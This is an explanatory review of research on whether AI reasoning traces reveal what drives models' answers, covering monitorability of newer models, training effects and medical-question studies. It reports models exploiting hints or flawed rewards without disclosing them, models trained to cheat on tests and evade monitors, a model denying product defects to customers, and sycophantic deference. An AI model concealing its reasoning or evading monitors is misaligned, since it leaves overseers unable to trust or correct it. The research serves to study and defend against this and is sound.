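When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it said that the model's traces were less informative than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The main comparison used the evaluations of Guan and colleagues, with the corrected measure and three added sets of tasks. OpenAI did not encourage the models to conceal their reasoning in these tests. GPT-5.6 Sol served as the reader for both models and saw either the trace alone, the actions and reply alone, or all three.

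The reader's predictions were worse for Astra than for Sol at most trace lengths when the reader had only the trace, and generally worse when the reader had everything. They were better for Astra when the reader had only the actions and final reply. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter traces that omit the evidence a reader needs, including more traces that are empty or nearly empty. When both models ran at medium reasoning effort, Astra wrote much less and scored lower on almost every test.

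Sol was the reader, so it may have understood its own traces better than Astra's, the kind of bias that Guan and colleagues warned about. This is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because no reader can learn much from an empty trace. On several tests, the gap also largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of similar length.

The gap did not close on the medical test in which the patient suggests a diagnosis. The suggestion changed how often Astra gave each answer, but even its longer traces contained reasons that looked independent of the suggestion. However, Astra's final replies mentioned the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so a doctor checking for this influence would benefit from reading Astra's reply as well as its trace.

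OpenAI concludes that Astra has less need and less tendency to write out its reasoning, which weakens both reasons Korbak and colleagues gave for expecting traces to be informative. The company told Axios that it had not intended the model to write less (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has written that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing" (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*). Newer models can also shape the content of their traces more than older ones can when told to, which is another reason for caution.

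OpenAI obtained these results using its own access to the raw traces. Outside users have to rely on summaries, and the AI Security Institute found that up to 80% of these were missing in its longest simulated cybersecurity tasks.

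## What training does to the truthfulness of traces

Training can evidently change what a trace reveals as a side effect, since OpenAI did not set out to make GPT-6 Astra write less. The reward for correct answers could affect the truthfulness of traces in two ways.

On hard problems, training favours outputs in which the written steps help produce the answer, so it can make the model depend more on its trace. A trace that helps produce the answer is at least a partial account of how the model reached it. But a recipe like DeepSeek-R1's doesn't reward the model for naming what influenced it. If a doctor's opinion moved the model to answer C, a trace containing only pharmacological arguments gets the same reward as one disclosing that the model deferred to the doctor.

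### Anthropic's training experiments

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the first effect is strong enough to increase disclosure. In their hint tests, the traces that left out the hint seldom seemed to help the model reach its answer. They reasoned that training on harder problems would make the model use its trace more and therefore mention hints more often. They trained an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and programming problems and tracked how often its traces disclosed the hints.

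The rate rose by 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, but these are relative gains from a low start, so the rise was probably no more than about 11 percentage points on either. The rate then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, despite much more training.

In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for choosing the wrong answer hinted at in each prompt, for instance in a snippet of grading code. The model learned to do so on more than 99% of the prompts, but in more than half of the test settings it disclosed using the hint in less than 2% of its traces. In one of Anthropic's examples, the question is which food or condition increases the risk of cancer, and the hint points to fish. The model writes a long argument for fish and never mentions the hint.

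This shows that a model can learn to exploit a flawed reward without saying so in its traces. It is weaker evidence that the reward trained the model to conceal anything, since an honest trace would have received the same reward.

### Early gains that depend on the training problems

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, followed two small reasoning-trained models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, through further reinforcement learning. The researchers varied the training problems but based the reward only on correct answers and format. Another language model read the traces and, in most tests, predicted whether a planted hint had influenced the answer. Its score, from 0 to 1, was the product of the two rates that Guan and colleagues use.

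| Training problems | Largest gain by step 300 | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except following instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

These averages probably exaggerate the contrast between the two periods. The early figure is the best result from the first 300 steps, so chance alone would tend to make it positive, and the later figure is measured from that peak. The averages also include some losses. When Qwen3-4B trained only on science, its traces became slightly less informative on science questions and much less informative on programming.

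Problems that require a model to follow instructions exactly helped most, even late in training. Qwen3-4B peaked at 0.64 when it trained for 600 steps on the other three kinds of problem and then 600 on instruction-following, compared with 0.54 for a model that never trained on instruction-following. The smaller model reached 0.57, compared with 0.42. Some of this gain may come from the extra training, since the comparison models trained for only 800 steps.

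The correlation between a model's capability and how informative its traces were varied by subject and was sometimes negative. After training only on instructions, the smaller model was worse at many tasks, but its traces were more informative.

Xiong and colleagues looked inside the models for an explanation and found that informative versions tended to have lower entropy, meaning less random outputs. This could partly be an effect of the measure, because a more consistent model changes fewer answers by chance, and a reader can't predict those changes from the trace. Informative versions also attended more to the prompt, both while writing the trace and while answering. They tended to attend less to the trace while answering.

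The attention results fit poorly with the theory that training makes traces truer by making models rely on them. A model that attends closely to the prompt may be more likely to mention a hint in the prompt, whether or not its answer depends on the trace. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could give a "false sense of monitorability". But attention is an imperfect guide to what a model relies on. Xiong and colleagues also altered the conclusion at the end of a trace and checked whether the answer changed with it. The more informative versions of Qwen3-4B usually did better on this test too, though the results for the smaller model were less consistent.

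### Agreement between the trace and the answer

A model can earn a reward for correct answers by memorising them. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained small models on as few as eight mathematics problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came close to its maximum reward after 55 steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302. Llama then gained 10.8 points on MATH-500, a set of problems outside its training, and Qwen gained 29.7.

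The researchers had another language model judge whether each trace was consistent with its answer and contained the information needed to justify it. They call this "faithfulness", but it is closer to soundness, because the judge saw only the text and had no evidence of what produced the answer. Among correct answers, Llama's were supported by their traces much less often than Qwen's were. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama had memorised answers. In a related experiment, they labelled most of the training problems with wrong answers, and Llama's reward rose almost as fast as it did with correct answers.

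Before reinforcement learning began, researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama on 43,500 mathematics problems, once with full reasoning traces and once with only the final solutions. The version trained on full traces wrote traces that supported its answers more often, and it learned more from the later rewards. It did best when it had also been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. However, low agreement between traces and answers doesn't explain every failure to learn. On science problems, the traces of all the models usually supported their answers, but Llama still learned less than Qwen on most tests.

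Rahman's and Anthropic's results are compatible because a trace can support an answer without revealing what influenced that answer. The argument for fish might pass Rahman's test if its steps led to fish, but it would fail Anthropic's. Xiong and colleagues' measure is closer to Anthropic's, although it also penalises false alarms. Both studies found that scores rose early in training, then improved much less or not at all.

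The two studies conflict more on problem difficulty. Anthropic expected hard problems to increase disclosure, but when Xiong and colleagues trained the smaller model on problems it solved in at most half of its attempts, its score averaged 0.21, compared with 0.39 after training on easier ones. They suspect the model earned too few rewards on the hard problems to learn much. Claude presumably solved more of its training problems, so the two results may not contradict each other.

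Guan and colleagues found that longer traces are generally more informative, but Xiong and colleagues found that raising the smaller model's token limit during training from 4,096 to 8,192 lowered its average score from 0.36 to 0.29. The results may differ because Guan and colleagues varied how long a model reasoned after training, whereas Xiong and colleagues varied how much it could write during training, when a model with more room may learn to ramble.

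### OpenAI's study of the whole training process

In December 2025, OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning at the scale of its leading models did not make traces materially less informative. OpenAI was more pessimistic in its study of 10 November 2026, which measured how four parts of a model's development affected two abilities that could make traces less informative. The four parts were the initial training on text, the architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on text that other models had generated.

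OpenAI expects growth in two abilities, taken together, to make models harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. The first is the ability to solve problems without a trace, which improves with better text prediction and some changes in architecture. The second is controllability, the ability to follow instructions about the trace itself, such as an instruction not to use the word "antibiotic" in a trace on the warfarin question. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase controllability.

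The finding on reinforcement learning differs from an earlier one by OpenAI, which tested 13 reasoning-trained models in March 2026 and found that controllability fell with further training. Current leading models followed instructions about their traces between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often failed even after writing in the trace that they were failing. Both findings could be right, since the later study found only that reinforcement learning *can* increase controllability, and its effect may depend on the tasks and the model.

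OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for informativeness, because they measure what a model could do, which may differ from what it normally does. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which generally writes out its reasoning but can leave information out when told to. The proxies are still a reasonable warning, because direct tests also found a decline in Astra. Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute report that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

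If a monitor reads the traces during training and penalises those that look bad, the model can learn to stop writing about the bad behaviour while continuing to do it. OpenAI therefore tries not to score traces during reinforcement learning. It discovered that it had accidentally scored them for several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, and found no clear evidence that this made the traces less informative. It still expects that strong enough pressure from scoring would make them less informative.

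### Counterfactual simulation training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a trace if it helps a reader predict how the model would answer a different question. On the warfarin question, their method would work like this:

1. Ask the question with the remark "Her doctor suspects new liver disease" and again without it. Suppose the model answers D with the remark and C without it.
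2. Give a second language model, the simulator, the trace and answer from the version with the remark. Ask it to predict the answer without the remark.
3. If the simulator predicts C, count the trace as faithful. If it predicts D, have the original model rewrite its trace to state the doctor's influence, and try up to ten times until the simulator gets it right.
4. Train the model to make the faithful traces more probable and the unfaithful ones less probable.

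In symbols, with x for a question, r for a trace, y for the model's answer and g for the simulator's prediction, the test in step 3 is:

score = 1 if g(x_with, r_with, y_with, x_without) = y_without, and 0 otherwise

If a trace supports liver disease using only the laboratory results, the simulator would predict D and the trace would score 0. A trace that gives C as the best explanation but defers to the doctor would score 1. The method doesn't discourage deference, and it penalises a trace that attributes to the remark an influence it did not have.

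Hase and Potts tested this mainly on gpt-oss-120b. They scored the simulator with the square root of the product that Guan and colleagues use, and the score rose by 31 to 48 points out of 100 on four sets of questions. On the set that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator caught 87% of the answers that a cue had changed, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. When the simulator saw only the answers, it predicted no better than before, so the improvement came from the traces. The training also worked on cues that the model had not seen, and it usually lowered the model's accuracy on the questions by only a point or two.

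In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the last doughnut, which her husband had been saving, and the user says they think it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed and called the act minor. After training, it first judged the act unacceptable, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the same answer as before. The answer was just as sycophantic, but readers could now see from the trace that the model was deferring to the user.

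Asking for a faithful trace helped much less than training. The most effective instruction tried on Qwen3-235B, which described the test to the model, left it 25 points below the trained version. Rewriting was also faster than reinforcement learning with the same reward, taking two hours to reach a score that reinforcement learning took more than ten to reach. Reinforcement learning lengthened traces to 187 words, but rewriting kept them at about 135, so a more truthful trace does not have to be longer.

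The improvement was mostly limited to cues in favour of an option. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34 to 72 for these cues, but only from 53 to 57 for cues against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. When Hase and Potts replaced the cues with a variety of related questions, accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four sets, that gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from its traces. Training on cues did not help with the related questions, nor did training on those questions help with cues.

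This suggests that the model mostly learned to report one recognisable kind of influence. A doctor's opinion in a referral letter resembles the training cues, but the patient's sex does not. Bürger and colleagues found that the patient's sex affects many small steps of a diagnosis, and Hase and Potts did not test influences of that sort.

### Rewarding information about the output

Anwar and colleagues train traces to be informative without choosing in advance what a reader will want to know. They reward the mutual information between the trace and the output, given the prompt. With X for the prompt, Z for the trace and O for the output:

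I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

H stands for uncertainty, so this is how much reading the trace reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output once they have seen the prompt. An earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), relates it to a particular property Y of the output, such as whether the model's code cheats:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

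The total is the information about Y plus the information about everything else in the output. Increasing the total must help with some property, but it avoids harming others only if training never removes useful information from the trace. The paper acknowledges that training might remove some.

To estimate the information, Anwar and colleagues sample n traces for the same prompt and compare how probable each output is after its own trace and after the others:

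rᵢ = (1 / length of oᵢ) × [log P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log(average over k of P(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

Suppose the model writes four traces on the warfarin question. The first two make the answer C 90% likely and the last two make it 10% likely. The average is 50%, so if the first trace ends in C, its reward is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If all four traces were so vague that each left C 50% likely, the reward would be zero.

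The full method adds a cap on the reward within each group, so the model gets no extra reward for making its most informative traces even more informative. It also limits how far the probability of an output after a given trace may move from the original model's, because otherwise the model could earn the reward by giving ordinary words a private meaning. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model can't learn to fool a particular one.

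Anwar and colleagues first tried to repair models that they had deliberately made worse. They had trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to pass the programming tests it could see while evading a monitor. The model cheated in 86.3% of its programs, and a monitor reading its traces caught only 1.4% of the cheating. After the repair, the model cheated in 26.6% of its programs, and the monitor caught 37.4% of those cases with few false alarms. When they instead rewarded longer traces, up to the same average length as the repaired model's, the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating.

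Another model, a version of gpt-oss-120b, had learned to deny product defects to customers and to hide its reasons. It denied 55.6% of defects before the repair and 24.5% after. The share of denials that a monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. Its traces stayed about the same length.

Part of the improvement in both cases is a change in behaviour. Anwar and colleagues distinguish "revelation", in which the model does the same thing but writes about it, from "replacement", in which it writes different steps and acts differently. In the programming case, most of the rise in working programs came from replacement. A drop in cheating isn't evidence that the traces became more truthful. Better evidence comes from comparing the traces with the programs. Before the repair, the model often described a general solution in its trace while writing a program that only reproduced the expected test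 results. Afterwards, its traces more often described what the program did.

The method also helped with undamaged models. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reader of partial traces became 5 to 11 points more accurate at predicting whether the reply to a harmful request would be safe, with safe and unsafe replies weighted equally. The plans in the traces matched the replies more often, although the model's answers did not depend more on its traces. To check whether the models had simply learned to copy the answer into the trace, Anwar and colleagues removed such copies, and the gains largely remained.

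The reward, as defined, can miss the influence of a hint. It compares outputs to the same prompt, so it is zero when the prompt alone determines the answer. If the doctor's remark makes the model choose D after every trace, each trace predicts D equally well and gets zero reward, whether or not it mentions the doctor. Hase and Potts avoid this by comparing two prompts, but they have to know which influence to vary. Anwar and colleagues ran one test with a cue on gpt-oss-20b, but they measured whether passages of the trace affected the answer, not whether the trace acknowledged the cue. The share of traces with at least one passage that affected the answer rose from 24% to 32%, which could be due to chance.

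Neither method has been tested under the conditions a commercial model would face. Hase and Potts did not combine theirs with the usual training for correct answers, which might undo the improvement. Anwar and colleagues say further work must establish whether their gains survive continued training and deliberate attempts at evasion, especially as models get better at working without a reasoning trace.

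## Medical questions: whether the answer follows from the written reasoning

Traces usually improve accuracy somewhat on medical exam questions, but less for stronger models. In *Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning*, Bi, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning-trained models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families 15 sets of 200 multiple-choice questions. They varied the trace from no text to as much as the model chose to write. Traces raised accuracy by 15–20% for the smaller models and 5–10% for the larger ones, and most of the gain came from the first 256 tokens.

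*Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering* (Antaki, Mikhail and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 260 paywalled questions, which the model is less likely to have seen in training. GPT-5 got 95.0% right at low reasoning effort, which left little room for improvement, and 96.5% at high effort, a difference of four questions. The smallest version, GPT-5-nano, improved from 77.3% to 83.1%. The researchers dropped the "minimal" setting after it did worst in a trial of 26 questions, so their main results don't show how GPT-5 does with almost no trace.

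One possible reason for the small gains is that many exam questions test recall. Naming the drug that treats a disease takes only recall, whereas a question that involves a calculation or a sequence of events may need several steps. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason or Not to*, let two models that were not reasoning-trained decide for each question whether to write steps, and compared this with writing them every time.

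| Questions | Model | Accuracy, always writing steps | Accuracy, writing steps when the model chooses | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeadQA (Spanish health exams) | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.9% | 68.0% | +1% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.0% | 71.7% | −19% |
| MedMCQA (Indian medical exams) | Llama-3.1-8B | 58.3% | 56.7% | −3% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 52.7% | −23% |
| MedQA (US licensing exam) | Llama-3.1-8B | 64.7% | 64.0% | −8% |
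| | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1% | 54.6% | −14% |
| PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts) | Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8% | 72.8% | +7% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 73.2% | 72.8% | −47% |

Accuracy fell slightly in six of the eight comparisons. Qwen usually wrote considerably less, but Llama wrote only a little less and sometimes more. When the researchers instead asked Qwen for steps of a fixed length, its accuracy tended to peak at 200–300 words and then decline.

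These results fit the idea that recall questions don't need written steps, but they don't test it. Zhan and colleagues had no condition in which the models never wrote steps, and did not report accuracy separately for recall and multi-step questions. *MediQAl* (2025), a set of French exam questions, separates the two kinds. On questions with several correct options, reasoning-trained models outscored their base versions by 9.87 points when the question required reasoning and by 3.51 when it required only understanding. This comparison includes everything the models gained from the extra training, so the trace may account for only part of the difference.

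Written steps can also lower accuracy on routine work with medical text. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks based on real clinical text in nine languages. Asking for written steps made 86.3% of the models consistently worse. In *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025), researchers had Qwen3 models assign standard codes to German tumour diagnoses. Turning on the reasoning trace often lowered accuracy and made the models take more than 100 times as long.

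### Changing a clinical detail in the question

If a trace describes how a model reached its diagnosis, changing an important fact about the patient should change the trace. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested this with 14 models and 200 questions from each of four sets: MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical part of MMLU. A program changed one detail in the question, and the model answered again from the beginning. The change could be to the patient's age or sex, from a word such as "mild" to its opposite, or from "reports fever" to "does not report fever".

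One question was which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the program changed "acute" to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and chose the same drug, acetazolamide.

Xu and colleagues sorted the results by whether the new trace mentioned the changed detail and whether the answer changed:

| Model | Mentioned, same answer | Mentioned, new answer | Not mentioned, same answer | Not mentioned, new answer |
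|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 open-weight models | 7.6% | 2.9% | 72.9% | 16.6% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 (8B, reasoning-trained for medicine) | 3.6% | 0.7% | 79.5% | 16.2% |
| 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 5.9% | 7.5% | 50.9% | 35.8% |
| Meditron-7B (medical model) | 13.5% | 8.4% | 25.6% | 52.5% |

In 72.9% of cases, neither the trace nor the answer responded to the edit. The share was at least 68% for every open-weight model except the last two in the table. Those two often changed their answers without mentioning the edit, so they were not clearly better at following the question. Meditron-7B got only 24% of the original questions right. The 72.9% excludes GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, because the researchers stored only the answer letters from these models.

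Keeping the same answer after an edit was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and never agreed that an edit had made a different option correct. For 98.5% of the questions, both thought that the original answer still held or that the question had become ambiguous. The stricter clinician also considered 27% of the edited questions invalid. The criticism of the models is therefore about what their traces left out.

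That is weak evidence when the detail doesn't matter. The invented warfarin trace never mentions that the patient is 67. If someone changed her age to 75, an equally good trace could still leave her age out and choose C, but Xu and colleagues would count this as a failure. More than half of the edits appear to have changed only age or sex, judging by how often the program could make each kind of edit. Another language model, which judged whether the reasoning used the new detail, put the overall figure at 74.3%. This rules out a simple word-matching problem, but it doesn't show that the trace needed the detail. The mountain sickness trace is a clearer failure because it describes a different question.

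The researchers showed the clinicians 75 cases in which an edit to the question had changed a model's answer, and both clinicians judged 10 of the new answers harmful. In one of these cases, changing the patient's demographic details led a model to treat signs of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as non-urgent.

### Damaging the trace itself

Xu and colleagues then kept the question the same and edited the trace. They cut it in half, deleted or reordered steps, changed a number, or added an irrelevant sentence, and let the model continue. The median change in accuracy across all 14 models was about zero, and for 11 of them the change was at most 1.6 points in either direction.

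Accuracy can stay stable even when many answers change, as with the LogiQA questions of Lanham and colleagues. Cutting the trace short changed the answer 26% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B, 30% for Mistral-7B, and 11% for Gemma-2-9B, the more accurate model. Yet the edits as a whole barely changed the accuracy of Llama or Mistral. The written steps therefore influenced the answers somewhat, even if they did not make them more accurate.

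The edits were also mild, and none deliberately replaced a medical claim with a false one. The program that changed numbers could alter the 2 in "Step 2", and one of its irrelevant sentences was a reminder about the order of arithmetic operations. After most edits, the model still had the question and most of its reasoning, and it could write the missing part again. A stronger test would change step 4 of the warfarin trace to state that the antibiotic speeds up the breakdown of warfarin.

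In a third test, nine open-weight models answered without writing out steps. Answering directly raised scores by a median of 0.4 points, but by 12.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 10.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. None of the nine was reasoning-trained, which may explain why Bi and colleagues found gains where Xu and colleagues did not.

Xu and colleagues call the traces "decorative", meaning that they don't drive the final answer. They note that a decorative trace doesn't necessarily misdescribe the decision and may still help a doctor check the answer. Together, their tests are good evidence that these models did not need their written steps on these questions. The tests are weaker evidence about current models, because none of the open-weight models had more than 14 billion parameters and only two were reasoning-trained.

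### Hiding the facts that a step cites

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues tested three stronger commercial models, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 MedQA questions. The models wrote up to five reasoning steps in their final reply, each with a short quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quoted passage at a time in the question with "[REDACTED]" and asked the model again. They did not edit the steps and could not see the hidden traces.

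Hiding a quotation changed the answer for 10% of GPT-5's steps, 11% of Gemini's and 12% of Claude's. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that most steps didn't individually cause the answer.

The researchers' example shows why this is hard to interpret. A baby boy has "recurrent bacterial infections", silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disease. When the researchers hid the phrase "recurrent bacterial infections", the next sentence still said that the boy had been in hospital several times "due to his bacterial infections". Hiding the phrase therefore removed almost no information and gave no reason for the answer to change. The other findings would probably have been enough for the diagnosis even without the infections, and deletion tests often miss a step's role when other information can replace it.

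Hiding a quotation lowered accuracy for all three models, from 92% to 90% for GPT-5, from 86% to 78% for Claude and from 89% to 84% for Gemini. The hidden facts therefore helped the models, though a single fact was usually not enough to decide the answer. Afolabi and colleagues report that hiding quotations helped more often than it harmed, and they take this as a sign that the models invented reasons afterwards, but this misreads their figures. For GPT-5, hiding a quotation made a right answer wrong 5% of the time and a wrong answer right 31% of the time. Because GPT-5 originally got 92 questions right and only 8 wrong, it lost between four and five correct answers on average and gained between two and three.

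Their hint test produced a much larger effect. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to the question, with B being wrong. GPT-5 chose the wrong option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations acknowledged the hint in 51% of cases, and the other two models' never did. When the hint was correct, no model acknowledged it. The true rates of acknowledgment could be somewhat higher, because the replies had room for only two to four sentences of reasoning and a program searched them for set phrases about the hint. Even so, a reader would usually have seen a medical argument for an answer that came from the hint.

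### Misleading evidence and bare assertions

Patient records can contain mistakes that look like established facts, for example when a doctor copies an old misdiagnosis into a new note. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared two kinds of misleading statement on 8,627 questions. One was a made-up clinical claim that supported a wrong option, and the other only asserted that this option was correct. On the warfarin question, the first might describe an invented link between the patient's symptoms and liver disease, while the second would only state that the answer is D.

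They tested a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.4, all reasoning-trained. They measured disclosure on a subset of 1,153 questions.

| Model | Chose the wrong option: false evidence | Chose the wrong option: assertion | Final reply omits the statement: false evidence | Final reply omits the statement: assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1 (14B) | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
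| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The bare assertion was more persuasive than the false evidence, yet replies mentioned the assertion less often. When it was attributed to an authority, the share of GPT-5.4's answers that matched it rose by 71 points, compared with only 4 points when it was attributed to the patient. The two open-weight models mentioned the misleading statement in 81–98% of their traces, much more often than in their replies. GPT-5.4's trace is hidden, so its users can see only the replies.

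The researchers then asked whether traces that did not mention the misleading statement had helped produce the wrong answer. They selected 40 such traces from the distilled R1 model, all ending in the wrong option. Following Macar and colleagues, they left out the misleading statement, gave the model longer and longer portions of each trace, and let it finish each portion 30 times.

As the model received more of the trace, it became more likely to choose the wrong option, even though the misleading statement was gone. The wrong answer typically reached a probability of one half about 35% of the way through the trace with false evidence, and 72% of the way through with a bare assertion. False evidence seems to affect the reasoning early, while an assertion has more of its effect near the conclusion. However, the researchers did not compare these traces with ones written without a misleading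 statement, so the late rise might be normal for this model.

In these cases, the wrong answer followed from the written reasoning. The misleading statement influenced the trace without being mentioned in it, much as a patient's sex influenced the traces studied by Bürger and colleagues. The result comes from 40 selected traces of one fairly small model, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

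A reader can sometimes detect the influence anyway. Linzmayer and Elhadad had a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, look for answers influenced by something other than the clinical facts. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary answers. When it read gpt-oss-120b's traces, it caught 46% of the misled answers, and 78% after they gave it a description of typical signs of outside influence. When it read final replies instead, it caught at most 32% for any model. The 78% is probably too high, because the researchers had derived the signs from the same data.

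### Reasoning about medical images

When someone edits a model's reasoning and the answer changes, the model may have used the reasoning or deferred to whoever seemed to have written it. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations using questions about X-rays and other scans. They tested two small medical models that read images and text, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B.

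Suppose the question is whether the heart is enlarged, and the model writes that it "appears to be enlarged". The researchers would change only this finding so that the text implied No instead of Yes. They then either presented the edited text as outside evidence or placed it directly before the model's answer, where its own reasoning would be.

LLaVA-Med gave the answer implied by the edited text in 33.3% of cases when the text was presented as outside evidence, and in 73.5% when it was put in the position of the model's own reasoning. For MedGemma, the rate rose only from 55.9% to 61.6%. Rewording the text without changing a finding altered at most 3.3% of answers in any condition.

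The researchers also varied the label on the edited text while still presenting it as outside evidence. LLaVA-Med adopted the implied answer 24% of the time whether the label named a senior radiologist or a medical student, and 16% of the time when it read "Your own earlier finding". MedGemma followed the senior radiologist slightly more often than the student, 46.1% against 42.5%. It also changed its answer 9 percentage points less often when the researchers removed an instruction to trust the evidence. Deference therefore explains part of MedGemma's behaviour but little of LLaVA-Med's.

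This is good evidence that the two models used the text they were given, but the task made that easy. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged 11 words and MedGemma's 30, so changing one finding often came close to changing the stated answer. The models followed edits most often when the edits changed whether a finding was present. When the researchers switched left and right, LLaVA-Med followed the edit only 17% of the time and MedGemma 47%, even when the edited text was placed where the model's own reasoning would go. A radiologist should therefore be especially careful about assuming that the model used the side named in its reasoning.

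These results are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues, who mostly removed or rearranged text, whereas Bhowal and colleagues changed the medical finding on which the answer rested. A model may be able to answer without a missing step and still base its answer on a false one.

### How medicine differs from mathematics

In a long calculation, the model has to work out intermediate results, and a wrong one usually makes the answer wrong. Many medical questions don't require such steps. *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) sorted the questions in 11 biomedical tests using a program that agreed with experts 81% of the time, and the program classified only 32.8% of them as needing complex reasoning. A model may be able to answer many of the others from memory, even after a written step is deleted.

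The answer options also help the model. In step 2 of the warfarin trace, it rules out two of the four options without establishing what happened, and a model may recognise a right answer that it would not have thought of unprompted. Afolabi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the Other Answers". Every model they tested became substantially less accurate, which suggests that the models had partly relied on recognising a familiar answer.

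A trace can still help a model recall facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) examines facts that a model has stored but can't produce when asked directly. In its example, a model asked about the early concerts of the band Oasis may retrieve the venue's name after writing about Manchester's music clubs in the 1990s. Similarly, listing common drug interactions might remind a model of the right antibiotic. Each sentence would then help without being a logical step towards the answer, and several other sentences might have worked as well. The trace would therefore improve accuracy but score low on deletion tests.

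Models do need the trace for some medical problems, such as the thyroid cases that Bürger and colleagues selected. Whether a model needs the trace therefore seems to depend more on the type of question than on whether the question is medical.

### Open cases and newer models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with fixed options. In practice, a doctor may give the model a long, untidy record and ask what is wrong. The model then has to decide which facts matter and think of possible diagnoses, so it may depend more on its trace than it does in an exam. It could also settle on a familiar diagnosis at once and write the rest of the trace to fit it. *MediQAl* hints at how models handle open questions. It reports that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 often invented candidate answers in their traces, turning the question into a multiple-choice one.

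The October 2026 survey *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* identifies faithfulness as the clearest gap in the evaluation of clinical reasoning. It cites the direct test by Afolabi and colleagues and notes that no version exists for free-text answers or for patients followed over time. It also found no clinical study that compared written reasoning with a model's internal activity. For an editing test on open-ended cases, clinicians would need to decide whether two differently worded diagnoses mean the same thing and whether an edit should have changed the diagnosis.

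The research also hasn't tested whether the strongest current models' answers depend on their written reasoning. GPT-5.4 is the most capable model in any of these studies, but Linzmayer and Elhadad could examine only its final replies. OpenAI's medical test of GPT-6 Astra used the raw traces, but the company did not edit them to see whether the model's diagnoses depended on them.

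## Medical questions: whether the written reasoning is sound

A doctor can judge whether a trace is medically sound even if the model would have given the same answer without it, as in many deletion and editing tests. For the warfarin trace, the doctor would check whether the antibiotic slows the breakdown of warfarin, whether normal liver tests make D unlikely, and whether anything important is missing.

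Some graders are doctors who rate the text on a general scale or against a list of criteria. Others compare it with a reference answer written by an expert or with the reasoning in a published case report. The comparison takes many hours, so researchers often have another language model do it. Most graders see only the final reply.

### Ratings by doctors

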